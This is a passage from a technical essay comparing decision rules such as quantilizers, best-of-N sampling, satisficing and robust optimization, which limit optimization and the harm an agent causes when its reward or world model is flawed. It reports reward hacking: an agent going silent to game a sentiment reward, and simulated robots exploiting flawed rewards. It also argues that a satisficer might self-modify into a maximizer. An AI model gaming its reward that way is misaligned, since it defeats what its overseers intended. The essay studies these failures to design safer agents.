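In simulation, SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor by controlling each rotor directly, and controlling a four-legged robot. When the vehicle was about to leave its path, only a small range of actions would bring it back. SAC steered further away because the states there allowed more randomness, whereas PPO braked and turned back. SAC did better in three other tasks because its bonus for randomness kept it from settling on a mediocre solution too early.

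SAC and PPO differ in many ways besides entropy, so the comparison alone is weak evidence about the cause. The researchers got stronger evidence by modifying SAC to estimate action values both with and without the entropy bonus, and to use the values without it wherever the two differed widely. This largely corrected SAC's behaviour with the vehicle and the quadrotor.

These failures come from adding the bonus to the value of future states. Random choice alone does much less harm here. In the example with numbers, suppose the agent instead applied softmax at temperature 1 to plain values. In the good state, it would almost always pick a number in the narrow range, because a loss of 20 is much worse than a gain of 1. The good state would then be worth about 1 and the bad state -1, so the agent would choose the good state 88% of the time. Softmax on the plain optimal action values satisfies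 the same Lipschitz bound as Xu's policy.

Xu acknowledges that smoothness has a drawback and also raises a concern about language models. A softmax policy gives some probability to every answer with a nearly optimal reward, and some of those answers will contain subtle errors or fabrications if the reward model fails to penalize them.

### As the temperature goes to zero

As the temperature falls toward zero, a softmax policy approaches argmax. For a single decision, the limiting policy splits probability equally among the tied best actions, or in proportion to their base weights if there is a base distribution.

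In long tasks the limit can be different. Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues prove in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that with finitely many states and actions, the policy approaches the optimal policy closest to the base distribution. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the states the policy visits. Such a policy may neglect one of two equally good actions if the other leads to states with more freedom of choice.

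Suppose two actions are equally good, but the first leaves the agent with two equally good options at every later step, and the second leaves it with only one. The first action brings a bonus of T log 2 at each later step. With γ = 0.9, these bonuses add up to 9T log 2. Softmax divides this by T, leaving 9 log 2, so the odds in favour of the first action are 2⁹, or 512 to 1, however low the temperature. In a three-state simulation by Jhaveri and colleagues, the policy likewise settled on one of two optimal actions in one of the states.

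They also give a way for the agent to keep choosing both actions. The agent computes its action values at a temperature that falls to zero faster than the one it uses to choose, for instance T² instead of T. The future bonuses then stop affecting the comparison in the limit, and with a uniform base distribution the agent ends up choosing equally among all the best actions. Both limits are optimal policies for the original rewards, so neither can be continuous at ties such as the lake robot's. The Lipschitz bound of 1/(2T) grows without limit as T falls to zero.

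## Quantilizers

In a softmax policy, a base distribution mainly stops duplicate options from gaining weight. A quantilizer relies on it much more heavily, because it can make an action at most a fixed number of times as likely as the base distribution does. Jessica Taylor introduced quantilizers in a 2016 workshop paper. According to *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, Taylor was concerned with agents whose utility function leaves something out, such as one that makes money on the stock market without regard for whether this causes a crash. If the base distribution weights each action by how likely a person is to take it, a quantilizer is a compromise between imitating that person and maximizing expected utility.

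A q-quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and samples from the top fraction q of its base distribution P. At q = 0.1 it samples from the top 10%, and at q = 1 it imitates P. As q goes to zero, the quantilizer approaches argmax over the actions that have nonzero probability under P.

Several actions may tie at the edge of the top fraction. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formula that handles this without an arbitrary tie-break. Let the cutoff M be the smallest number for which the base distribution has a probability of at most q of taking an action with expected utility above M. The quantilizer then takes action a with probability

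- P(a)/q if U(a) is above M,
- (P(a)/q) × (q - P(above))/P(tied) if U(a) equals M,
- 0 if U(a) is below M.

P(above) is the total base probability of the actions above the cutoff, and P(tied) is the total for those exactly at it. The tied actions share the remaining probability in proportion to their base probabilities.

### The bound on harm

Let c(a) be any nonnegative cost of action a, such as the harm that the agent's utility function leaves out. The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost of sampling from the base distribution.

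To prove this, we first show that no action has a probability above P(a)/q. This is immediate for actions above or below the cutoff. At the cutoff, P(above) + P(tied) is at least q, so the fraction in the formula is at most 1. Writing Q(a) for the quantilizer's probabilities, we then have

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (P(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) × Σ P(a)c(a).

The proof makes no assumptions about the utility function, so the bound holds however wrong that function is. In contrast, the regret bound of 2e became useless for the lake robot once e included the value of the fishing net.

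Suppose a trusted person in the robot's place would cross the ice one time in 100. The person's expected damage to the net is 0.3 per trip, so a 0.1-quantilizer's is at most 3:

| Probability that the ice holds | Argmax crosses | 0.1-quantilizer crosses | Expected loss to the net's owner, quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | either | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| 0.91 | 1 | 0.10 | 3 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 0.10 | 3 |

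Even when the ice is certain to hold, the quantilizer crosses only one time in ten, whereas a softmax robot at temperature 1 almost always crosses.

No other rule gets more expected utility while satisfying this bound for every possible cost. For a cost that is 1 for a single action a and 0 for all others, the bound limits that action's probability to at most P(a)/q. To maximize expected utility under these limits, a rule gives each action its maximum probability, starting with the highest-ranked, until the total reaches 1. This is what a quantilizer does. Quantilizers therefore also solve a worst-case problem over unknown costs.

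The bound is only useful if the base distribution's expected cost is low. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. If the omitted effects of a person's actions are +30 half the time and -30 the other half, they average zero, but a 0.1-quantilizer might choose only actions from the -30 half. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that if omitted effects average at least -k under the base distribution and are never better than +c, the quantilizer may lose up to k/q + (1 - q)c/q from them. With k = 0, c = 30 and q = 0.1, that is 270. If omitted benefits have no upper limit, there is no guarantee.

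### Jumps at the cutoff

Quantilizers are not continuous in beliefs when there are finitely many actions. A quantilizer uses only the ranking of the actions, so multiplying all utilities by the same positive number doesn't change its policy. As we saw with softmax, a continuous rule with this property can't depend on utilities.

A quantilizer's action probabilities jump when two actions swap places at the cutoff. If each has base probability b, the swap moves a probability of up to b/q from one to the other. With ten equally likely actions and q = 0.1, the quantilizer is the same as argmax, and the swap moves all of the probability. With 1,000 equally likely actions and the same q, each of the top 100 gets a probability of 0.01, so a swap at the cutoff moves only 0.01. A swap between the best and second-best actions, which would change argmax's choice, then has no effect because both stay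 in the top group.

But a single error in the world model can cause many swaps. To bound their total effect, suppose the base distribution's expected utilities are spread continuously, with a density of at most r near the cutoff. An interval of width w in that region then contains a base probability of at most r × w. If no expected utility changes by more than e, we can bound the change in policy as follows.

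1. The cutoff M moves by at most e, because every action that is now above M + e was above M before.

2. Suppose an action drops out of the top group. Its new utility is at most the new cutoff, so at most M + e. Its old utility was therefore between M and M + 2e.

3. Actions in that interval have a total base probability of at most 2re. The quantilizer multiplies this by 1/q, so its policy changes by at most

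2re/q

in total variation distance.

If the utilities are uniform on 0 to 100, r is 0.01, so with q = 0.1 and e = 1 the bound on the change in the policy is 0.2. The true worst case is half of this, because as much probability must enter the top group as leaves it, and at most a band of width e on each side of the cutoff can change places.

A smaller q doesn't always make the policy more sensitive, because the density near the cutoff may also fall. If utilities have an exponential tail with scale s, the density at the cutoff is q/s, so the bound is 2e/s for every q small enough to put the cutoff in the tail.

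Having many actions doesn't help if their utilities are bunched together. Suppose the lake robot has 500 slightly different paths across the ice and 500 around it, all equally likely under the base distribution. The value of every path across depends on the same p. As p passes 0.9, all 500 become better than all the paths around at almost the same point, and a 0.1-quantilizer switches from always going around to always crossing. The bound allows this switch because r is very large when hundreds of paths have nearly the same utility.

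### Errors in the base distribution

With the utilities fixed, the policy is continuous in the base distribution, but it can magnify errors. If two base distributions are d apart in total variation distance, the resulting policies are at most d/q apart. If the cutoffs differ, let the new distribution be the one with the higher cutoff. Any action that gains probability under it must be at or above the new cutoff. That action was above the old cutoff and already had its full share P(a)/q, so it gains at most 1/q times the rise in its base probability. These rises add up to at most d. If the cutoffs are equal, a similar comparison of the actions tied at the cutoff gives the same bound.

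If an imitation gives the trusted person a 2% chance of crossing when the true chance is 1%, the 0.1-quantilizer therefore crosses 20% of the time instead of 10%. This doubles the owner's expected loss from 3 to 6.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the appeal of quantilizers with an analogy. If only one apple in a large heap is rotten, an apple chosen at random is very likely safe, even if nobody has checked it. It then asks where trusted distributions come from. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model trained to imitate people, which is a natural candidate, is an unreliable safeguard. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator can't rule out actions that the person would never take, so it gives them some probability, and an optimizer can exploit this. The paper proves a version of this for an idealized Bayesian imitator and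 an agent whose Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the imitator is limited. The imitator gives more probability to behaviour that is simple to describe, and seeking maximal reward may be simple to describe.

In an experiment with the language model Mixtral, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher and rewarded it for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. They gave the agent a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (natural-log units) for the whole conversation. The agent learned that a silent teacher often gets an empty reply, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, and it used much of its budget to switch to silence. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the untrained teacher's behaviour to the 10-nat agent's in 85% of cases and to the 20-nat agent's in 89%.

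A quantilizer's KL divergence from its base distribution is at most log(1/q), or 2.3 nats at q = 0.1. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a q of about 1 in 22,000, so the experiment provides little evidence about quantilizers with a moderate q. But the theoretical problem remains. If the imitator assigns a probability of 0.001 to a disaster that the person would never cause, a 0.1-quantilizer may cause it with probability 0.01.

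Cohen and colleagues address this problem with a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the person assigns to it. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with probability equal to the shortfall. With high probability, the imitator never overstates how likely the person is to take an action. A quantilizer that capped each action's probability at 1/q times the imitator's would therefore satisfy the cost bound relative to the actual person. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and the agent must sometimes stop and wait for a human.

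An accurate imitation may also leave a quantilizer with little to choose from. If the person would always go round the lake, the robot can never cross, however good the ice is.

### Likely steps, unlikely plans

MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a language model quantilizes each token with q = 0.5. No token becomes more than twice as likely as under the base distribution, but a particular sequence of 20 tokens can become 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely. Each line of a harmful program may be ordinary even though a person would almost never write the whole program.

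One solution is to quantilize whole plans, which raises the probability of any plan by at most a factor of 1/q. This preserves the guarantee but leaves much less freedom at each step. If a 20-step plan can become at most ten times as likely, each step can become only about 1.12 times as likely on average. The agent also has to generate and evaluate at least 1/q whole plans to get a good sample from the top fraction.

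Quantilizing each step separately is acceptable if the steps are independent and the harm of each step depends on that step alone. The expected harm of each step, and therefore the total, then grows by a factor of at most 1/q. The program doesn't meet these conditions, because its harm comes from the combination of its lines.

### Sampling in language models

Best-of-N sampling is the widely used method most similar to quantilization. A language model generates N answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The system can return an answer only if the model generates it at least once, and the probability of that is at most N times the answer's base probability. Best-of-10 therefore has the same bound on expected harm as a 0.1-quantilizer.

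Best-of-N has no sharp cutoff, so swapping two neighbours in the ranking has less effect than it can have in a quantilizer. With 1,000 equally likely answers, a swap shifts less than 0.0001 of probability under best-of-10, compared with up to 0.01 under the 0.1-quantilizer. The bounds on the total effect of an error have the same form for both methods, though. If two reward models that differ by at most e score the same N answers, they can rank different answers first only when the top two scores are within 2e of each other. When the density of scores is at most r everywhere, the probability of this is at most 2reN.

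Drawing more samples also increases exposure to errors in the reward model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, tested best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. As N grew, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising. They prove that the loss from reward errors can grow in proportion to √N × ε, where ε is the root-mean-square error of the reward model on typical answers. The inequality behind their upper bound also applies to quantilizers, where it implies that the average size of the reward error on the chosen answers is at most ε/√q. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) measures performance by how often an answer beats a comparison answer, and derives a bound whose error term grows in proportion to N.

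Huang and colleagues propose a rule that replaces the quantilizer's hard step with a ramp. It gives answer y the probability

P(y) × max(r(y) - λ, 0)/β,

where r(y) is the estimated reward, β is a positive number that sets how cautious the rule is, and λ is a cutoff chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. An answer that rises past the cutoff starts with probability zero and gains weight gradually. This policy maximizes expected reward minus β times a penalty for departing from the base distribution, the chi-squared divergence.

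The ramp is smooth and also limits harm. The penalty is strongly convex, so by the same argument as for softmax, the policy moves by at most e/(2β) in total variation distance if no estimated reward changes by more than e. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the cutoff λ is at least -β, so no answer becomes more than 1 + R/β times as likely as under the base distribution. With R = 100 and β = 10, a reward error of 1 moves the policy by at most 0.05, and expected harm is at most 11 times that of the base distribution. A softmax policy weighted by the same base distribution is equally smooth at T = 10, but it can make an answer up to exp(10), or about 22,000, times as likely.

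In Huang and colleagues' experiments, best-of-N became less accurate as N grew, but this rule did not. Other researchers have tried different remedies. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) samples from the distribution that standard training from human feedback aims for, instead of searching for the highest-scoring answer, and finds that errors fall consistently with more computation. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps best-of-N but lowers the estimated reward of answers that are unusual for the model, since the reward model may be accurate only on typical ones.

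### The cost in performance

A quantilizer gives up some expected utility by design. If utilities are uniform on 0 to 100, a 0.1-quantilizer averages 95, close to the maximum of 100. The loss is greater when good actions are rare under the base distribution. On ice that is certain to hold, the lake robot gets 1 on average instead of 10. If a person would find a brilliant solution one time in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer finds it at most one time in 100,000.

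Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, consider quantilizers among several ways to limit optimization, based on the idea that exploiting a flawed reward takes more optimization than doing the intended task. They expect quantilizers to reduce performance significantly, because the restriction applies to all of the agent's planning and not just to the harmful parts, and they conclude that the safety benefit is unlikely to justify this loss. They don't measure the loss, and they acknowledge that most methods of limiting optimization remain untested in frontier AI systems.

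Carey's experiments, on a much smaller scale, had mixed results. They used three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. For example, a one-legged robot that was supposed to hop forward was rewarded for leaning forward, and a pinball player could raise its score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained to maximize the flawed reward exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better than these agents by the intended standard. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations only in the hopping task, and only at q = 0.01. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Lack of data may have contributed, since the top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is only about four games.

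Whether limiting optimization hurts performance also depends on how performance is measured. Best-of-N with a small N always gets a lower average score from the reward model than with a large N. But on GSM8K, where Huang and colleagues could check the answers, the smaller N was sometimes more accurate.

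## Satisficing

A quantilizer's cutoff depends on how the actions rank against each other. A satisficing agent instead fixes a target in advance and accepts an option that reaches it, without looking for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon developed the idea in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) for people and firms that can't compare every option. He estimated that sixteen moves from a middle-game chess position allow about 10²⁴ sequences, but that a player who only wants a clearly good position can examine fewer than 100. According to Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), research on satisficing has since divided into two largely unconnected literatures.

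### Three versions

When several options reach the target, a satisficer may take the first one it finds, take any of them, or keep its current option as long as that is good enough. It also needs a fallback for when no option reaches the target.

With a target of 5 and the detour as its fallback, the lake robot finds crossing acceptable when its value, 100p - 90, is at least 5, which requires p to be at least 0.95. The detour is worth 0, so it never meets the target. All three versions take the detour below p = 0.95 and cross above it. The target moves the jump from p = 0.9 to p = 0.95, but a small error in p near 0.95 can still change whether crossing is acceptable.

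The satisficing robot also loses more at its jump than an argmax robot does. An argmax robot switches where its two options are equally good, but at p = 0.9499 the satisficing robot goes round and gives up 4.99 in expected value, even if its estimate is exactly right. The value it expects jumps from 0 to 5 at the threshold. The maximum theorem and the regret bound of 2e don't apply, because the robot isn't maximizing.

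A well-chosen target avoids this loss. In one of Simon's examples, a person selling a house receives offers one at a time and accepts the first that reaches a set price. Simon shows that the best price is what the seller can expect to get by refusing today's offer and continuing optimally. At that price, selling and waiting are equally good, so wrongly accepting or refusing an offer close to it costs little. By contrast, if waiting would bring only $12,000 on average, a seller with a target of $15,000 loses $2,999 by refusing an offer of $14,999. But to calculate the best target, the seller needs the probabilities of all future offers, which satisficing was meant to make unnecessary.

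The three versions differ when more than one option is acceptable. With a target of -5, the detour always qualifies and crossing qualifies from p = 0.85. A robot that takes the first acceptable option never crosses if it considers the detour first, so its behaviour has no jump. If it considers crossing first, it crosses from p = 0.85, where it loses 5 by crossing. Its beliefs and utilities are the same in both cases. Simon remarks that we can't predict which of several winning moves a chess player will choose, because no theory predicts the order in which people examine their options.

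If the robot instead picks at random among the acceptable options, its probability of crossing jumps from 0 to 0.5 at p = 0.85. The jump is smaller when many options are already acceptable. If n options are acceptable and one more becomes so, the new option gets a probability of 1/(n + 1), and the policy moves by that much in total variation distance. But if the lake has 500 paths across and 500 around, all the paths across become acceptable together and the jump is 0.5 again.

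### Keeping the current option

A robot that keeps its current option as long as it meets the target changes course less often. Suppose the robot has been crossing the ice, its target is -5, and p drifts between 0.89 and 0.91 from day to day. An argmax robot would switch each time p passed 0.9, but this one keeps crossing until p falls below 0.85. By its own estimate, it never loses more than 5 per trip by continuing to cross.

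The price is that its behaviour depends on history. At p = 0.9, a robot that started on the ice crosses, while one that started on the shore goes round. And because the detour is always acceptable, a robot that leaves the ice never returns, even when the ice is certain to hold and crossing is worth 10. One morning at p = 0.849 instead of 0.851 therefore changes every later trip. The robot jumps less often, but each jump has longer consequences. (Whether memory of this kind makes an agent safer is a separate question.)

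Simon also let the target change. It rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so a robot that has gone round for months might raise its target above 0 and try the ice again. Reinhard Selten later built a formal theory of such adjustments. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) describes a test of it by Rosenfeld and Kraus, who analysed 98 decision-making programs written by computer science students. The programs generally stopped searching on a variable once they reached its target, and they often changed the target during the search. Selten's theory does not explain where the first target comes from.

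*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a learning rule that similarly tends to stick with an action. The rule scores each action by multiplying its share of past trials by its average reward minus the target. If an action's average reward exceeds the target, each further trial raises its score, so the agent settles on it. If every action's average falls short, each further trial of an action lowers its score, so the agent keeps switching between actions. This fits the paper's finding that exploration doesn't settle when the target is too high.

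### Robust satisficing

The satisficers above treat their estimates as exact. A robot whose target is 5 will cross when it estimates the probability at 0.951, even though it would fall short of the target if the true probability were slightly lower. *Robust Satisficing* (Long, Sim and Zhou, 2023) proposes a rule that accounts for how far an action could fall short of the target if the estimate is wrong.

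The decision maker sets a target τ for the expected cost, at or above the lowest expected cost under the estimated distribution P̂. The rule then chooses the action with the smallest k, zero or more, such that

expected cost under P ≤ τ + k × (distance from P to P̂)

for every possible distribution P. When P is P̂ the distance is zero, so the action must meet the target if the estimate is right. If the estimate is wrong, the cost may exceed the target, but by at most k for each unit of distance. Long and colleagues call the smallest such k the fragility of the action. They mostly measure distance by Wasserstein distance.

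Suppose the lake robot accepts any action whose expected utility is within 5 of the best. If it estimates a 0.93 probability that the ice will hold, the best expected utility is 3, so the target is -2. The detour meets this target whether or not the ice holds, so its fragility is 0 and the robot takes it. At an estimate of 0.96, the best is 6 and the target is 1. Only crossing meets this target, so the robot crosses. If the ice were certain to break, the estimate would be off by 0.96 and crossing would fall 91 short of the target. The fragility of crossing is therefore 91/0.96, or about 95, since smaller errors give lower ratios. The robot's action switches at an estimate of 0.95, where the fragility of the chosen action jumps from 0 to about 95.

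Long and colleagues show that fragility follows from five properties and a technical continuity condition. In each, the "excess" is the cost minus the target.

- If one action's excess is at least as high as another's in every scenario, it is at least as fragile.
- Multiplying the excess by a positive number multiplies the fragility by the same number.
- Pooling two risks gives a fragility no higher than the sum of their separate fragilities.
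- An action that meets the target in every scenario has a fragility of zero.
- An action that misses the target on average under the estimated distribution has infinite fragility.

The fifth property contains the satisficer's threshold. With a fixed target of 5, crossing has a fragility of 100 when the estimate is exactly 0.95 and infinite fragility when it is lower.

### Bounding outcomes and bounding choices

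Fragility resembles a Lipschitz constant because it limits how much the expected cost can rise per unit of error in the world model. But it does so for a fixed action as the true distribution varies. A bound on the agent's choices would limit how far the chosen action moves as the estimated distribution varies. Neither bound implies the other. In Doyle's example, the controller's choices vary smoothly with its model, but a tiny model error makes the system unstable. A robust satisficer can have low fragility and still switch abruptly between two very different actions.

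A small error can change the choice a lot even when actions lie on a continuum. In a portfolio problem that Long and colleagues study, fragility is the largest share of the money in any one stock, so the rule spreads the money as evenly as the target allows. Suppose three stocks have estimated returns of 3%, 1.01% and 0.99%, the target is 2%, and there are no other constraints. The least fragile portfolio puts 49.75% in each of the first two stocks and 0.5% in the third. If the estimates for the second and third stocks are swapped, almost half of the money moves from the second to the third, while the fragility stays at 0.4975.

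Like regret, fragility covers only the costs that the agent counts, so no value of k limits the loss to the fishing net's owner.

Long and colleagues tested the rule on ten simulated stocks with a sample of 30 days. They limited the average loss on the worst 5% of days to 10% of the capital. The portfolio that maximized the average return in the sample, subject to this limit, lost 25% on the worst days in 10,000 new samples. Robust satisficing reduced this risk. For the same average return, it often had smaller losses on the worst days than robust optimization, which guards against the worst member of an ambiguity set. Its results also changed smoothly with the target, while the results of robust optimization sometimes jumped when the size of the ambiguity set changed slightly. The decision maker chooses the target, and the sample stayed the same, so the comparison doesn't show how the portfolio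 responds to a change in beliefs.

Sim, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing*, extend the method to cases where the estimated distribution comes from a regression whose coefficients may be wrong. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate the coefficients.

2. Find the highest expected reward under the resulting distribution.

3. Set a target at or below that reward and find the lowest fragility K with which an action can reach it.

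4. Set a second target, no higher than the first, and choose the action with the smallest θ such that its expected reward falls short of this target by at most K × (distance between distributions + θ × error in the coefficients), for all distributions and all coefficients.

In case studies of wine investment and product pricing, this gave higher rewards at lower risk than maximizing on the estimates, especially when data were scarce. The bound now covers errors in the agent's own estimates, but it still concerns the reward from a fixed action. Sim and colleagues also prove that if the target in the third step equals the highest estimated reward and the estimated distribution contains no impossible values, the chosen action maximizes estimated reward. The agent's choice can then jump in the same way as it does under argmax.

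Lowering the target makes the agent more robust. If the agent can mix its actions and rewards are concave, a target halfway between the best estimated reward and the best guaranteed reward at least halves the fragility. For example, at an estimate of 0.95, the lake robot reaches a target of 5 by always crossing, with a fragility of 100, and a target of 2.5 by crossing half the time, with a fragility of 50.

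### Satisficing without probabilities

In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) defend robust satisficing as a standard of rationality. Simon recommended satisficing because people lack the time and computing power to maximize. Schwartz and colleagues argue that in many decisions even an agent with unlimited computing power could not maximize expected utility, because the evidence doesn't determine the probabilities. For example, a 17-year-old choosing a college can't say how likely she is to lose interest in biology, or what student life will feel like.

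Robust satisficing means choosing the option that stays acceptable under the widest range of errors. If a student wants to study biology, and Brown has three suitable biologists while Swarthmore has one, Brown remains acceptable after more departures. The student doesn't need to know how likely anyone is to leave. A person saving for retirement could look for the strategy that yields $1 million under the widest range of conditions, instead of the one with the highest expected return. This differs from preparing for the worst case, which may be impossible to specify.

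Robustness here is the largest error that still leaves the outcome acceptable, and fragility is how steeply the outcome worsens as the error grows. With an estimate of 0.97 and a target of 5, crossing still meets the robot's target if the estimate is off by up to 0.02. Choosing the most robust option is still an argmax, so the choice jumps where two options are equally robust. Schwartz and colleagues say that a robust satisficer is "still trying to maximize something".

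The jumps may come in better places, though. Several excellent colleges may be nearly tied in expected utility, so a maximizer's choice among them depends on tiny errors. Schwartz and colleagues point out that these colleges can still differ substantially in how well they turn out if things go wrong. A student who compares their robustness may then have a clear winner.

In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) raise two difficulties for robust satisficing in long-term policy. The first is that a measure of robustness may be a probability measure in disguise. If we prefer an option because it is acceptable in more scenarios, we seem to assume that the truth is more likely to lie in a larger set of scenarios. They suggest this worry may be answerable. The second is that an agent that cares about robustness needs a reason to settle for "good enough" in each scenario. They find a possible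 justification in approval voting, where voters may support as many candidates as they like. Each scenario counts as a vote for every policy that does well enough in it, and the policy with the most votes wins.

### Aiming at an aspiration

A satisficer accepts anything above its target. An aspiration-based agent tries to land on the target on average, or within a range that can also have an upper limit. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, give an algorithm for this. It can handle several measures at once, such as the number of apples and their total price. With one measure and an exact target, it works as follows:

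1. For each action, compute the range of expected totals that the agent could still achieve after taking it.

2. Choose a candidate action freely. If its range includes the aspiration, take it. If its range lies entirely on one side, choose another action from the other side and randomize between the two so that the average is right, giving the free choice as much probability as possible.

3. After acting, give the next state an aspiration at the same relative position within its own range, and repeat.

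If the world model is correct and the environment has no loops, the expected total equals the original aspiration.

Mixing makes the choice continuous in some places. Suppose the lake robot aims for an average value of exactly 5. When crossing is worth more than 5, the robot crosses with probability 5/(100p - 90), which is 1 at p = 0.95, 0.83 at p = 0.96 and 0.5 at p = 1. It crosses less often as the ice gets safer because it needs fewer crossings to average 5. In general, if the two mixed actions differ in value by w and each estimate is off by a small amount e, the mixing probability changes by up to about e/w. The choice is therefore very sensitive to errors when the values of both actions are close to the aspiration.

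Below p = 0.95, no mixture of crossing and detouring averages 5. If the robot then falls back on the detour, its probability of crossing drops from 1 to 0 at p = 0.95. If it instead gets as close to 5 as it can, it keeps crossing until p falls to 0.9, then switches abruptly to the detour, as argmax does. A relative aspiration also produces a jump. A robot that aims for 80% of the way from its worst option to its best crosses 20% of the time just below p = 0.9 and 80% of the time just above it.

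The jump disappears only if the aspiration approaches the detour's value faster than the advantage of crossing shrinks to zero. For example, if the robot aimed for a tenth of the square of its best expected utility, its probability of crossing would rise steadily from 0 at p = 0.9 to 1 at p = 1.

The agent's choices can also jump at other points in the full algorithm. An action joins the set of possible counterweights as soon as its range reaches far enough, and the agent may then suddenly select it. With several measures, the algorithm also uses argmax to find the reference policies from which it calculates the ranges. Dima and colleagues guarantee the expected total, which again bounds the outcome.

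### Could a satisficer still maximize?

The blog post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes an agent that values paperclips and has a target of 9. It meets this target once it is 90% sure that it has built ten. If the agent can modify itself, an easy way to reach such a target is to turn itself into a maximizer. A maximizer of the same utility function achieves at least as much as a satisficer, so this plan is acceptable if the target is within reach.

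The argument shows only that a satisficer may choose a maximizing plan. How likely it is to do so depends on how it searches. If it samples from a base distribution until it finds an acceptable plan, it acts as a quantilizer whose q is the share of that distribution that reaches the target. If that share is 20%, a plan can become at most five times as likely as under the base distribution, but if it is one in a million, a plan can become a million times as likely. Ambitious targets are therefore much more dangerous than modest ones. A robust satisficer, by contrast, has a reason to choose extreme plans, because a large stock of spare resources could secure its target under a wider range of conditions.

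An upper limit on the aspiration rules out plans whose expected total is too high. Dima and colleagues note that even if their agent starts with no upper limit below the maximum, its aspirations can shrink as it acts, so that it later avoids maximizing where an ordinary satisficer would not.

Even with a limit on the expected total, an agent can reach a moderate average by mixing a maximizing plan with a very bad one. To discourage this, Dima and colleagues suggest making the agent prefer actions that keep the variance of the total low. They also suggest other criteria, such as staying close to a default policy and avoiding states from which the agent could cause great disorder. They advise against choosing the action that scores best on these safety criteria, since that would be optimization again, and propose a softmax-style random choice instead.

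## Robust and distributionally robust optimization

In robust optimization, the agent starts with the world models it considers possible. It finds each action's lowest expected utility across these models and takes the action for which this minimum is highest. Robust satisficing instead starts with a target and measures how badly an action could miss it.

### Worst-case choice over an ambiguity set

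The list of world models is the ambiguity set, a set of probability distributions over states. Call the lowest expected utility of an action its floor:

F(a) = the minimum of E_P[utility of a] over all P in the ambiguity set.

Distributionally robust optimization chooses the action with the highest worst-case expected utility over a set of probability distributions. *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity* (Tsang and Shehadeh, 2024) states the same rule for costs and shows that classical robust optimization, which guards against the worst single state, is the special case in which each distribution in the set puts all its probability on one state.

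The agent chooses an action with the highest worst-case expected utility over the set. If the true distribution belongs to the set, the agent's true expected utility is at least this worst case, but its regret can still be substantial. Suppose each action's expected utility varies by at most w across the set. Then the worst case of the best action under the true distribution is at most w below that action's true expected utility. The chosen action's worst case is at least as high, so the regret is at most w.

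Suppose the lake robot allows for an error of up to 0.05 in its probability estimate p and chooses the action with the highest worst-case value. Crossing has a worst-case value of 100(p - 0.05) - 90 = 100p - 95, and the detour is always worth 0, so the robot crosses when p is above 0.95. If its error is within 0.05, it never crosses when the true probability is below 0.9. But it still takes the detour at p = 0.9499 and crosses at p = 0.9501, so allowing for error moves the jump in its choice from 0.9 to 0.95 without making it smaller. The maximum theorem guarantees that the highest worst-case value is continuous in p, but not that the robot's choice is.

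In the two-state lake, this band is a ball in total variation distance. With more states, the choice of distance matters. Suppose the ice holds if it is at least 10 centimetres thick, and the robot is certain that it is 12. A Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1 centimetres contains beliefs that move 5% of the probability down by 2 centimetres, to just below 10. The floor of crossing is then 10 - 100 × 0.05 = 5, so the robot crosses. In general, it crosses if it is certain that the ice is thicker than 11 centimetres. This removes the large regret of the earlier robot that crossed ice 9.999 centimetres thick, but the robot's choice still jumps, now at 11 centimetres.

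A Kullback–Leibler (KL) ball gives no such protection. The KL divergence of P from the estimate is infinite if P gives positive probability to an outcome whose estimated probability is zero, so when the estimate puts all its probability on one state, the ball contains only that estimate. A robot that is certain the ice is 10 centimetres thick therefore crosses whatever the radius. In the two-state lake, a KL radius of 0.0207 allows the true probability to be as low as 0.90 when the estimate is 0.95, but only 0.964 when the estimate is 0.99.

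### A bet with two sides

The detour is safe in every state of the ice. Suppose instead that neither option is safe. An agent must bet on an event or against it, and wins 1 if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. It estimates the event's probability as p, with an error of up to r either way. Its worst-case expected payoff is 2(p - r) - 1 if it bets on the event and 1 - 2(p + r) if it bets against it. The first is higher exactly when p is above 1/2, so the agent's choice still jumps at p = 1/2, as it would if the agent ignored the possible error.

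Now let the agent bet on the event with probability x. If the event's true probability is q, the expected payoff is

(2x - 1)(2q - 1).

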